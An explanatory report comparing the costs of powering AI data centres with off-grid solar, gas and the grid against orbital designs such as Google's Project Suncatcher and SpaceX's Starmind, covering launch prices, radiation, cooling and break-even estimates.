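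The table applies these prices to the 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours that Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre uses each year.

| Power supply | Cents per kWh | Yearly power bill | Change in total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8.3 | $0.6 billion | |
| 44% solar, 2024 design | about 9 | $0.6 billion | +1% |
| 90% solar, 2024 design | 10.9 | $0.8 billion | +2% |
| Solar and batteries, sized for average sunshine | 13 | $0.9 billion | +4% |
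| The same with full gas backup | about 16 | $1.1 billion | +6% |
| Solar and batteries, 99% of hours, sunniest places | 15 | $1.1 billion | +6% |
| Solar and batteries, 99% of hours, West Texas | 27 | $1.9 billion | +16% |

None of the solar options is cheaper than the grid. In *Beyond the Grid*, Curcio (2026) finds that no on-site technology is cheaper than a delivered grid price of 9.2 cents, not even gas once the cost of a complete site is counted. Curcio also calculates that four-hour batteries can supply at most about 18% of a site's yearly energy. That limit probably assumes a battery no more powerful than the load, since four hours is a sixth of a day, or about 17%. The southern California design avoids this limit by using batteries four times as powerful as its load.

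### Whether solar is faster than gas

The case for off-grid solar depends on how soon it can supply power. To account for this, Newkirk and colleagues add the rent that chips could have earned during construction, at $2.40 per chip per hour, to the cost of the power. At a site in southeastern Colorado, this raises the cost of solar power from 29 cents to 73 cents per kilowatt-hour and the cost of gas power from 17 cents to $1.26. Gas rises more because the gas plant takes four years to build, while the solar farm takes two.

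By this measure, solar is cheapest in 85% of the 4,317 American locations tested. If a gas plant takes three years, that share falls to about 55%. H100 rents are now above $2.40 an hour, which makes a fast start even more valuable.

But xAI had its first gas-powered machines running in 122 days, and Anthropic's generators should arrive within two years. Newkirk and colleagues modelled permanent plants with new turbines, not rented turbines or gas engines. By their figures, if the Colorado gas plant took only two years, its power would cost 65 cents including lost rent, 8 cents less than solar. Off-grid solar therefore makes most sense for a company that can't get generators quickly. But such a company would also have trouble building the 90% solar design, which needs a full set of generators.

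### What companies have built

In August 2025, Reinhardt, whose company works on software for off-grid sites, knew of no AI data centre running on the 2024 design. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes the clearest example since then of a mainly solar system. It comes from the data centre developer Crusoe, the battery company Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos, and is meant for smaller data centres. Redwood's first battery installation for Crusoe, in Nevada, opened in 2025 and can deliver 12 megawatts, about a hundredth of what a one-gigawatt site needs.

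The large on-site projects with published details mostly use gas. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines in Armstrong County and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power of various kinds in 2026, including 2.7 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron. Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026) also describes developers turning to natural gas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reviews hundreds of permits and filings, including plans for truck-mounted turbines and converted jet engines, and questions how many of the planned plants will be built.

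AI companies buy a lot of solar power through the grid. Seven of the ten largest corporate buyers are technology and data companies, according to *Why America’s AI Leaders are Pumping Billions into Solar + Storage* by SEIA, the solar industry's trade association. One of Google's purchases is for 200 megawatts. These contracts help pay for new solar farms, but the data centre still draws power from other plants at night and still needs a grid connection, so they don't help a company whose problem is the wait for one.

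### Land, reliability and tariffs

Desert land is cheap. At the price Newkirk and colleagues assume, 32 square miles would cost about $12 million, a trivial part of the cost of the data centre. Getting permission to use all that land could be harder than paying for it. Baranko and colleagues favour West Texas, where 95% of the land is privately owned, because a developer there can avoid much of the federal permitting. Models can be trained far from users, so these sites don't have to be near cities.

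Data centre operators are used to having power 99.999% of the time, and a solar site that meets its load in 99% of hours would fall short for about 88 hours a year. Baranko and colleagues reply that a single gas plant isn't that reliable either. Outages and maintenance would stop the gas plant in S&P Global's figures for about 9% of the year, which supports their point. Batteries also give the operator hours of warning, enough to save a training run and pause it. Inference customers would tolerate interruptions less, so an off-grid solar site suits training better than inference.

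Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra computing, which in almost every location is more than it costs. Going from 99% to 99.9% isn't worth the cost anywhere. Reliability also depends on software that coordinates millions of panels with the batteries and generators, and Reinhardt says nobody has yet shown that such software works at this scale.

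If tariffs made panels and the first set of batteries 50% more expensive, power at the Colorado site would cost about 7 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Raising investors' required return from 7% to 12% would add more, about 12 cents, because nearly all the money is spent before the site opens. Tax credits can lower the cost, but in 2025 Congress moved up the end date of the main federal credit for new solar farms.

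A 90% solar site still needs gas delivered, but it burns only a tenth as much as a gas-fired site, which protects the owner if gas prices rise. The two would cost the same if gas rose about $3 per million Btu above the price in the 2024 model. This protection could have some value for Anthropic, whose fuel costs are uncapped.

### The price that orbit has to beat

Solar panels in orbit can get almost constant sunlight, so they avoid most of the cost of providing power through nights and cloudy weeks. To compete with solar power on Earth, they would have to supply electricity for less than about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1,300 a year for each kilowatt of steady power. That limit falls to about 11 cents if the 2024 design can be built at its estimated cost, and to 8.3 cents where a company can get grid power in time.

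## Google's Project Suncatcher: how a data centre in orbit would work

Project Suncatcher is Google's research plan to run its AI chips on solar-powered satellites. Its cost depends mostly on launch prices. At $200 per kilogram, launching the satellites would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power they supply, roughly what an American data centre pays for a kilowatt of grid power at full load. At about $3,600 per kilogram, which Google uses as the current price, the launch cost would be $14,700 a year per kilowatt. Neither figure includes the cost of building the satellites.

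### The design

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes clusters of small satellites that carry TPUs and exchange data by laser. A single large station wouldn't need the lasers, but it would be too big for any rocket, so people or robots would have to assemble it in space. The start-up Starcloud prefers that approach, with modules of about 40 megawatts docked to a central spine.

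Google's satellites would fly about 650 kilometres up, in an orbit that follows the line between day and night. Each would circle the Earth every 98 minutes and almost never enter its shadow. The orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to stay above the day-night line as the Earth moves around the Sun. The gravity of the bulge at the Earth's equator turns the orbit at the right speed, so the satellites don't have to burn fuel to do it.

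The example in Google's paper is a cluster of 81 satellites. If each had the power of a Starlink v2 mini satellite, which Google estimates at 28 kilowatts, the cluster would generate 2.3 megawatts. Generating one gigawatt would take about 440 such clusters, or 36,000 satellites.

### How much more sunlight a panel gets

Google says a panel in this orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at mid-latitude on Earth. Forethought estimates three to five times as much because it compares orbit with a good site for a solar farm, which is the fairer comparison for a company that could build in the American Southwest.

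Forethought's range is easy to check. Averaged over a year, a panel at a good site on the ground produces 28 to 32% of its rated power, while one in orbit produces about 95%. Sunlight above the atmosphere is also 36% stronger than the standard manufacturers use to rate panels. Together, these two advantages mean that a panel in orbit produces 4.0 to 4.6 times as much energy as the same panel on the ground.

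The steadiness of the sunlight may matter more than the amount, because a satellite needs few batteries and little backup power, both of which make off-grid solar expensive on Earth.

Cheap silicon panels wear out quickly in orbit. Forethought assumes they lose 8% of their output each year, which leaves 66% after five years. To still have full power then, an owner has to launch about 1.5 times as many panels as the computers need at first.

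### Flying 100 metres apart

The 81 satellites would stay within one kilometre of the cluster's centre, with neighbours roughly 100 to 200 metres apart. Each would follow a slightly different path around the Earth, but every path would take the same time, so the satellites could stay together without constantly firing their engines. A satellite at the edge would trace an ellipse around the centre once per orbit, moving up to 1,000 metres ahead and behind and 500 metres above and below.

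Without disturbances, this pattern would repeat forever. The Earth's equatorial bulge distorts it, but a small change to the cluster's shape corrects most of the distortion. In Google's simulation, the remaining drift for a satellite one kilometre from the centre is less than 3 metres per second a year, which small thrusters could correct. Doubling the cluster's radius would make room for four times as many satellites.

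Nobody has flown so many satellites this close together, and Google's result comes from a simplified calculation. Space debris is another difficulty. Starlink satellites have had no confirmed failures from debris, but each one manoeuvres to avoid objects 35 to 40 times a year. A satellite with others 100 metres away can't safely do this alone, so the whole cluster would probably have to move together.

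### Laser links between satellites

Google needs such tight formations because its chips have to exchange a lot of data. On Earth, each of its TPUs communicates at hundreds of gigabits per second. The paper sets a target of about 10,000 gigabits per second for each link between satellites, compared with 1 to 100 for commercial laser links in space.

Existing links between satellites are slow because they cover thousands of kilometres, and a laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 kilometres, a beam from a 10-centimetre telescope is at least 190 metres wide, so the receiver catches only about 1.6 millionths of a watt of the 5 watts sent. The fast transceivers used in data centres need about 150 times as much light to carry 9,600 gigabits per second across 24 channels of 400 each.

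Halving the distance quadruples the light that arrives, so this equipment could work at up to about 300 kilometres. At a few hundred metres, the beams are narrow enough that 16 small telescopes, each with its own beam, can replace one telescope in the same space.

In the laboratory, Google sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap, using parts anyone can buy. Even counting both directions, that is less than a fifth of the target rate, and neither end was moving. In orbit, the lasers would have to be aimed to within about 5 millimetres at a distance of 5 kilometres, an accuracy that commercial satellite links already achieve.

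Slow links would limit training more than inference, because chips that train a model together have to combine their results after every step, whereas a satellite can answer a user on its own. If a satellite carried 50 TPUs, a link that met Google's target would provide 200 gigabits per second for each chip, which is at the low end of what the chips use on Earth. Forethought expects orbital data centres to be confined to inference at first.

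### Radiation

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field block most radiation from space. In orbit, some of it gets through a satellite's shielding, gradually damages chips and occasionally changes a stored number. Google expects a TPU behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission.

Google tested the radiation tolerance of its Trillium TPU in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The memory was the first part to show problems, at 2,000 rad, which is 2.7 times the dose expected over five years in orbit. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested on a single chip, and the accumulated radiation caused no permanent failures.

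The margin depends on altitude. At 800 kilometres, according to Forethought, the radiation dose would be about 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, so the memory could start to malfunction within one or two years.

Temporary errors are the harder problem. During the test, a chip running a language model made an undetected error about once every 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, each chip would make about nine such errors a year. If the chip answered one request a second, about one answer in three million would be affected, which hardly matters for a chatbot.

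During training, an error on one chip can spread to the others when they combine their results. A group of 10,000 TPUs would have an undetected error about every six minutes. Google says the effect on training needs more study. Forethought doubts that these errors will be a serious problem, because no single chip holds the whole model and later training may correct the damage, but nobody has tested this at scale in orbit.

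At the rates Google measured, radiation would also crash or restart each of the servers that control the TPUs about once every 17 months. A restart is a minor problem if the server recovers without help.

### No technicians

Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, and in orbit nobody can replace them. Forethought assumes that 9% fail each year, based on Meta's experience on the ground. After five years, 38% of the computing capacity would be lost, although the average loss over that time would be only about 20%. The panels and radiators that served the dead chips would be underused. Failures could be rarer in orbit, where there is no dust or humidity, or more common because of radiation.

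Google's simplest answer to chip failures is to launch spare chips. Software would also have to detect faults and work around them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review of the field, argues that this software must handle changing power, temperature and connections, all of which operators on the ground can mostly keep steady.

### Sending answers to Earth

A satellite in low orbit stays in range of a ground station for roughly ten minutes at a time. To serve customers continuously, it would have to relay its answers through other satellites. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) therefore proposes two fleets. One would fly in formation and do the heavy computing, while the other would spread around the Earth and carry traffic to and from users.

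Radio links to the ground are enough for a pilot project, but Google expects a full system to need lasers, which have to track a fast-moving satellite through turbulent air. In 2023, NASA used a laser to send data from orbit to the ground at 200 gigabits per second.

Text would use very little of that. At the token speed measured earlier for a B200 chip, a 2.3-megawatt cluster would generate about 3.5 million tokens a second, which is only about 0.1 gigabits per second at four bytes per token. Video, or the data for a large training run, would need much more, so the ground link is also better suited to chatbots and agents.

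### Cooling in a vacuum

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries it away. In a vacuum there is nothing to carry it, so the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The power that leaves each square metre of a surface is

emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and emissivity measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a small rise in temperature makes a large difference.

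A flat radiator panel at 40°C (313 kelvins), coated in white paint with an emissivity of 0.92, gives off about 502 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,003 watts from both. Forethought subtracts 137 watts for heat that the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, which leaves 866. Getting rid of 100 kilowatts would therefore take about 115 square metres of panel. The table shows results for other temperatures, calculated the same way.

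| Radiator temperature | Net heat lost per square metre of panel | Panel area for 100 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| −40°C | 171 watts | 585 m² |
| 20°C | 633 watts | 158 m² |
| 40°C | 866 watts | 115 m² |
| 60°C | 1,148 watts | 87 m² |

Forethought's formula slightly understates the heat absorbed from the Earth. It assumes that white paint reflects the Earth's infrared radiation as well as it reflects sunlight, but paint that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this adds about 6% to the area needed at 40°C, though turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would reduce the area by more than that.

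These radiators are large, but one running at 40°C would have less than a third of the area of the solar panels needed to generate the 100 kilowatts, which would cover about 375 square metres if they were like Starlink's. The radiator can't run much hotter because the chips slow down at around 83 to 85°C and the coolant has to be cooler than the chips. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C.

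Weight is a bigger concern than area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, partly because their coolant leaves at about −40°C. At that rate, shedding 100 kilowatts would take 7.7 tonnes of radiator. Forethought estimates that thin carbon-fibre panels at 20 to 40°C could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to 280 to 590 kilograms.

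No one has flown radiators like these at the size a data centre needs. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram, which is seven times the space station's figure but half of Forethought's lower figure. In NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, says radiators are among the heaviest parts of Google's first satellite.

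### The first satellite

Google originally planned to launch two prototypes with Planet, an Earth-imaging company, by early 2027, 9to5Google reported. Instead, it launched one on October 1, 2026, and plans to launch a linked pair in 2027. The first satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. The chips had to survive strong vibration and up to ten times the force of gravity during launch, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*.

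In late October, the satellite returned its first answer, a haiku written by Google's Gemma 4 model. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes it as the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit. Starcloud had already run a Google model in orbit on another data-centre chip, an Nvidia H100 launched in November 2025.

The prototype generates up to 1 kilowatt and can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, attributes this to the limited power, while NPR gives a limit of 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Either way, the satellite can show whether TPUs survive in orbit, but not whether a satellite can run them continuously, as an orbital data centre would have to do to make use of the constant sunlight.

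Google wants the prototype to work for a year. The pair of satellites planned for 2027 will generate more power and test the laser link, so Google should learn more from them about whether the full design can work.

### What launch adds to the price of power

Google's cost argument treats the launch as a substitute for an electricity bill. It takes the price of launching a satellite and divides it by the satellite's power and its working life:

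launch price per kilogram × mass ÷ (power × years in orbit)

A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $200 per kilogram, the launch costs $115,000, or about $820 per kilowatt per year. Google's less rounded figure is $810. Heavier satellites cost far more for the same power:

| Satellite | Kilograms per kilowatt | Yearly cost per kilowatt at $3,600/kg | Yearly cost per kilowatt at $200/kg |
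|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 21 | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Iridium | 430 | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 188 | $135,800 | $7,500 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that power for American data centres costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, based on prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.09 to 1.4. At the 8.34 cents and PUE of 1.14 in Epoch AI's model, power costs $833 at full load, almost the same as the $810 for launch. But a data centre on the ground uses less electricity when its chips are idle. At Epoch AI's average load of 71%, its power cost falls to $591, while the launch cost stays the same.

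Google also compares the cost of launch alone with the full price of power on Earth. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, including its panels, radiators and lasers. Solar power for an off-grid data centre on Earth costs about $1,300 a year per kilowatt. If launch costs $810 a year per kilowatt, an orbital data centre could spend only about $500 a year per kilowatt on everything else except the chips before it exceeded that price.

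The $810 figure is probably too low for a data centre, because Starlink satellites are built for communications. Adding radiators at 170 to 360 watts per kilogram would raise the launch cost to between $920 and $1,040, though this counts some weight twice if Starlink's existing cooling could remove part of the heat. With radiators as heavy as the space station's, the cost would be about $3,900. Even without heavier radiators, panel wear would raise the $810 to about $1,230 if the computers can use only the power that remains after five years.

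Google's calculation leaves out the saving from not needing a building, a substation or land, which would strengthen the case for orbit. In Epoch AI's model, the building and its electrical equipment cost about $1,500 a year per kilowatt. Google says its calculation isn't a full economic analysis, and only a comparison of complete systems can show whether a data centre costs less in orbit or on the ground.

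### Whether launches will cost $200 per kilogram

Google expects launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX keeps improving at its past rate. Since SpaceX's first successful rocket, its price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. Google's projection starts from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy, when the price was about $1,800 and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. At that rate, reaching $200 would take almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 more tonnes.

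That would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, at 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for ten years. It would take almost 250 a year if each flight carried 150 tonnes, as Forethought assumes for a fully reusable Starship. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026, and American regulators had approved no more than 145 launches a year from its sites.

The result is very sensitive to the rate of improvement. Google found that reasonable choices of data gave rates of 18 to 24%. At 24%, SpaceX would need to launch about 100,000 tonnes to reach $200, but at 18% it would need about 860,000.

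Recent launch prices have also fallen more slowly than the curve implies. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. If they weighed 575 kilograms each, they added more than 1,400 tonnes, which on the curve would bring the price down to about $1,100 per kilogram. Forethought puts the 2026 price at about $1,500. This may be because SpaceX has little competition and can keep its savings as profit, but customers still have to pay the higher price.

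Google's second method estimates the cost of Starship from its parts and fuel. A flight would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it threw the rocket away each time, and no more than $60 if it used each part ten times. Forethought's estimates are similar, at $475 and $93. Forethought estimates $228 if SpaceX reused only the lower stage, so reaching $200 probably requires reusing the upper stage too. SpaceX hadn't recovered an upper stage for reuse by early 2026.

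With each part used ten times, SpaceX could still charge customers up to $240 per kilogram if it kept the highest profit margin Google considers. Google would then be paying an AI competitor for every satellite it launched. New rivals such as Blue Origin could force the price down, but their rockets are several years behind SpaceX's.

Google also calculates what would happen if SpaceX launched about 70% less than the forecast requires. The price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and launch would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt per year. That is within Google's range for power on Earth, but launch alone would cost nearly as much as off-grid solar power, which costs $1,300. Beals told NPR that he doesn't expect computing in orbit to be cheaper within five years.

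The 370,000 tonnes in the main forecast would be enough for about 18 gigawatts of satellites like Starlink's. At the prices on Google's curve, launching them would cost about $110 billion, well below the $180 billion to $190 billion that Google expects to spend on capital investment in 2026 alone. The AI industry could therefore afford the launches, but it would have to buy nearly all of them while they still cost more than $200 per kilogram. Google says prices are unlikely to fall to $200 unless companies other than SpaceX launch large constellations, and suggests that AI satellites could provide the demand. The forecast therefore depends partly on companies building data centres in orbit before it is cheap to do so.

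## SpaceX's Starmind: what computing in orbit would cost

Starmind is SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million satellites that run AI chips on sunlight. Each kilogram launched would save about $200 in electricity, but launching it now costs about $1,500. Orbit saves more by avoiding the cost of a building, so an orbital data centre could cost the same as one on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram. At today's prices, published estimates put the full cost of computing in orbit, including chips, at one and a half to three times the cost on the ground.

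### The plan and the licence

In a January 2026 application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to American satellites, SpaceX called its system of computing satellites a first step towards a civilisation that "can harness the Sun’s full power", according to a notice from the FCC (2026). The first model of satellite, AI1, is 70 metres across. Its computers have a peak power of 150 kilowatts and an average of 120, according to *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page on the project. Lasers would send the results to Earth through the Starlink network. SpaceX is building a factory for the satellites in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to start deploying thousands of them as soon as late 2027.

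The computers on a million AI1 satellites would use 120 gigawatts on average. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that all American data centres together may use 59 to 96 gigawatts in 2030.

The FCC granted most of the application on November 25, 2026, in order DA 26-1273. The order allows SpaceX to use six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The radio frequencies in the order are only for backup and emergency control, because the satellites would mainly communicate by laser.

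The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the constellation. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) points out that SpaceX didn't have to post a bond that it would lose if it missed the deadlines. The FCC also said it wasn't its role to judge whether orbital data centres are commercially viable. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject the application, but that doesn't affect the licence terms he cites.

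The first deadline is several years later than Elon Musk's forecast. In early 2026 Musk predicted that orbit would become the cheapest place to run AI in two to three years, according to Forethought. SpaceX has been more careful with investors, warning them that its plans for AI computing in orbit are technically complex and unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026). Companies that sell shares list even unlikely risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail, but it does give investors reason not to treat Musk's date as a commitment.

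### How many launches it would take

SpaceX wants eventually to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year. Its own figure for AI1 is 70 kilowatts of computers per tonne of satellite, so each year's satellites would weigh 1.43 million tonnes. Putting them in orbit would take about 14,300 launches of 100 tonnes each, or 9,500 of the 150 tonnes that Forethought expects from a fully reusable Starship. If each tonne supported 100 kilowatts instead, the satellites would weigh a million tonnes and take 10,000 launches of 100 tonnes. SpaceX's prospectus says the goal "will require thousands of launches per year".

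Canales reports that American regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and that the rocket has reached orbit twice. SpaceX has more experience with its smaller Falcon rockets, which flew about 165 times in 2025. The table shows how much computing 145 Starship launches could carry in a year if each carried 150 tonnes. The last three masses follow from the launch costs or launch counts in each estimate.

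| Estimate of satellite mass | Tonnes per gigawatt | Starship launches per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 145 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watts per kilogram | 10,000 | 67 | 2.2 |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 14,300 | 95 | 1.5 |
| BCG | 20,000 | 133 | 1.1 |
| Bain | 23,000 | 153 | 0.9 |
| Forethought's slow scenario | 41,000 | 274 | 0.5 |

AI1 is supposed to weigh 14 kilograms per kilowatt including its AI servers, which is demanding, because a Starlink v2 mini weighs about 21 without any. The consulting firm BCG gives the area of SpaceX's new radiators as 110 square metres. If AI1 carries one of that size, the radiator would have to run at about 56°C to shed the average heat of the computers, close to the upper limit that Forethought considers practical.

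If each AI1 weighs 2.1 tonnes (150 kilowatts at 70 kilowatts per tonne), the first 100,000 satellites would take about 1,430 launches, or ten years at the rate regulators now allow. SpaceX would then need about 1,900 launches a year between the 2035 and 2038 deadlines, and about 3,600 a year, or ten a day, to launch the last half million satellites by 2040.

Some launches would have to carry replacement satellites. If a satellite lasts five years, as a Starlink does, 145 launches a year could sustain a fleet of about 50,000 satellites with 7.6 gigawatts of computers at peak. That would be as much computing as a large AI company has, but only 5% of what the licence allows.

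Regulators could approve more launches, and every serious forecast for computing in orbit assumes they will. In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030, but 18 Starships still make 1,095 flights in 2031 and carry about 4 gigawatts into orbit. That is more than seven times as many flights as SpaceX is now allowed to make.

### The launch price at which orbit breaks even

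In Epoch AI's model, electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs about $0.59 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. An orbital data centre has no electricity bill once it is running. The saving is about $300 per kilogram if it weighs 10,000 tonnes, and about $207 at AI1's weight. SpaceX could spend that much per kilogram on launch and break even, but only if the satellites cost nothing to build.

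The limit falls further because SpaceX would pay for the launch at the start, while the savings would arrive over five years. At a 9% return, savings of $0.59 billion a year for five years are worth $2.3 billion at the start, or about $160 per kilogram for AI1.

Orbit looks better if it is credited with avoiding the other costs of a data centre on the ground as well as electricity. In Epoch AI's model, the building, substations and fibre links cost about $1.5 billion a year, and maintenance, labour, land, taxes and water cost another $0.3 billion. Electricity brings the total to $2.4 billion a year, or $12 billion over five years. Forethought's separate model gives the same $12 billion for a site on the grid, excluding chips. Most of the possible saving from moving to orbit therefore comes from avoiding construction costs.

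At a 9% return, $2.4 billion a year for five years is worth $9.3 billion at the start. A gigawatt takes about 6,700 AI1 satellites, so SpaceX would have to build and launch each one for less than $1.4 million, not counting the servers and network equipment that a ground site would also need. The table shows how much of that would be left after paying for launch.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launching one AI1 | Left to build it |
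|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $3.2 million | nothing |
| $500 | $1.1 million | $0.3 million |
| $200 | $0.4 million | $1.0 million |
| $100 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $50 | $0.1 million | $1.3 million |

If the satellite cost $1 million to build, computing in orbit would break even at a launch price of about $190 per kilogram. If it cost $1.2 million, the break-even price would be about $90. Forethought estimates a similar break-even price, around $100, for a complete data centre. Below $200, the satellite's cost matters more than the launch cost, and halving the launch price again makes little difference. To build the satellite for $1.2 million, SpaceX would have to supply the solar panels, radiators, lasers and thrusters for $8 per watt of computing.

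Expensive power on the ground would only modestly raise the amount SpaceX could spend on each satellite, from $1.4 million to $1.7 million. The higher figure assumes the alternative is an off-grid site in Texas with solar panels, batteries and full gas backup, which would spend $1.1 billion a year on power.

The cooling advantage that SpaceX advertises is also small. SpaceX says its satellites cut the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude, but in Epoch AI's model, electricity for cooling and other overheads costs only about $73 million a year, less than 1% of the site's total cost.

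Forecasts of launch prices differ, and so do estimates of the current price. Space Daily (2026) reports that a team led by the Cambridge economist Alessio Terzi put the price at $3,868 per kilogram in 2025 and projects $273 by 2040. At $273 per kilogram, launching an AI1 would cost about $0.6 million, which leaves $0.8 million to build it. The consulting firm Bain & Company puts the Falcon 9's current cost at about $600 per kilogram, which is probably closer to what a launch costs SpaceX than to what customers pay. Prices for customers may not fall steadily. *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (Russell, 2026) reports that SpaceX is winding down the Falcon 9 and that its competitors want the industry to adopt a new pricing model.

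### Starcloud and the cost of energy alone

The boldest claim about cost comes from the start-up Starcloud, whose 2024 white paper estimates that a 40-megawatt data centre would cost $167 million over ten years on the ground and $8.2 million in orbit, about one-twentieth as much. Most of the $167 million is electricity, since 40 megawatts for ten years at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $140 million.

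The white paper leaves out the computers, on the grounds that they cost about the same in both places. That is reasonable for calculating the difference in dollars, but not for calculating how many times cheaper orbit is. At Forethought's hardware price, the chips for 40 megawatts cost about $1 billion, and a site that runs for ten years needs roughly two sets. With the chips included, the total is about $2.2 billion on the ground and $2.1 billion in orbit, a saving of 7% rather than a factor of 20.

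The remaining 7% depends on a very low launch price. Starcloud assumed $30 per kilogram, but its chief executive cited $500 in March 2026, according to a chart that Canales describes. At AI1's weight, 40 megawatts of satellites would weigh 570 tonnes. Launching them at $500 per kilogram would cost $286 million, or $571 million over ten years if they had to be replaced once. The launches alone would then cost more than three times as much as the electricity, cooling and backup power that Starcloud is trying to avoid.

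Comparing the price of a kilowatt-hour in orbit and on Earth has the same problem. Forethought finds that solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid solar power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. But it estimates that, at that launch price, a complete orbital data centre would cost $48.2 billion over five years, 28% more than the $37.6 billion for a site on the grid.

Investors are still funding computing in orbit. Starcloud added $250 million to its latest funding round in August 2026, at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). It has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing (Rising, 2026, *Data Centers in Space*).

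### Estimates of the full cost

Independent estimates of the cost of computing in orbit seem to differ widely, partly because some include chips and others don't. Engineer Andrew McCalip's published cost calculator, which excludes chips, puts a gigawatt over five years at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, making orbit 3.2 times as expensive. Adding Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion for computing hardware to both totals gives $76.7 billion and $41.5 billion, making orbit 1.8 times as expensive.

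Bain estimates that a 100-megawatt system in orbit costs about 50% more per kilowatt than a similar site on the ground. The estimate includes chips and assumes they cost the same in both places. If Bain's ground site costs as much as Forethought's, everything except the chips would cost about 2.6 times as much in orbit as on the ground.

| Estimate | Orbit ÷ ground, with chips | Orbit ÷ ground, without chips |
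|---|---|---|
| BCG, today | 2.5–3 | |
| McCalip | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Bain, today | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Forethought, $250 per kilogram | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Forethought, $100 per kilogram | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Forethought, $50 per kilogram | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Forethought's results are lower mainly because they assume future launch prices. Raising the launch price in its $250 case to today's $1,500 would add at least $18 billion per gigawatt, even for satellites as light as AI1. Computing in orbit would then cost about 1.8 times as much as on the ground, the same ratio as in McCalip's calculation with chips. Forethought's two cheaper cases also assume servers that are 17% and 54% lighter, so the launch price explains only part of the difference between the rows.

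BCG, the outlier, estimates that a megawatt costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Chips make up about half of the orbital total, or at least $330 million, which is more than the entire ground site costs, including its chips, power and building. Launches make up about a fifth, so even if they were free, orbit would cost about twice as much as the ground in BCG's model.

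BCG must therefore assume that orbit needs far more chips, or far more expensive ones. Satellite failures are the likely reason, since BCG allows for failure rates of up to 30% and says one fault may force the owner to retire a whole satellite. If launch prices fell by two-thirds and satellites weighed half as much, computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground with a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate. In BCG's most favourable case, with cheap Starship launches, larger satellites and a 5% failure rate, it would still cost 1.1 times as much.

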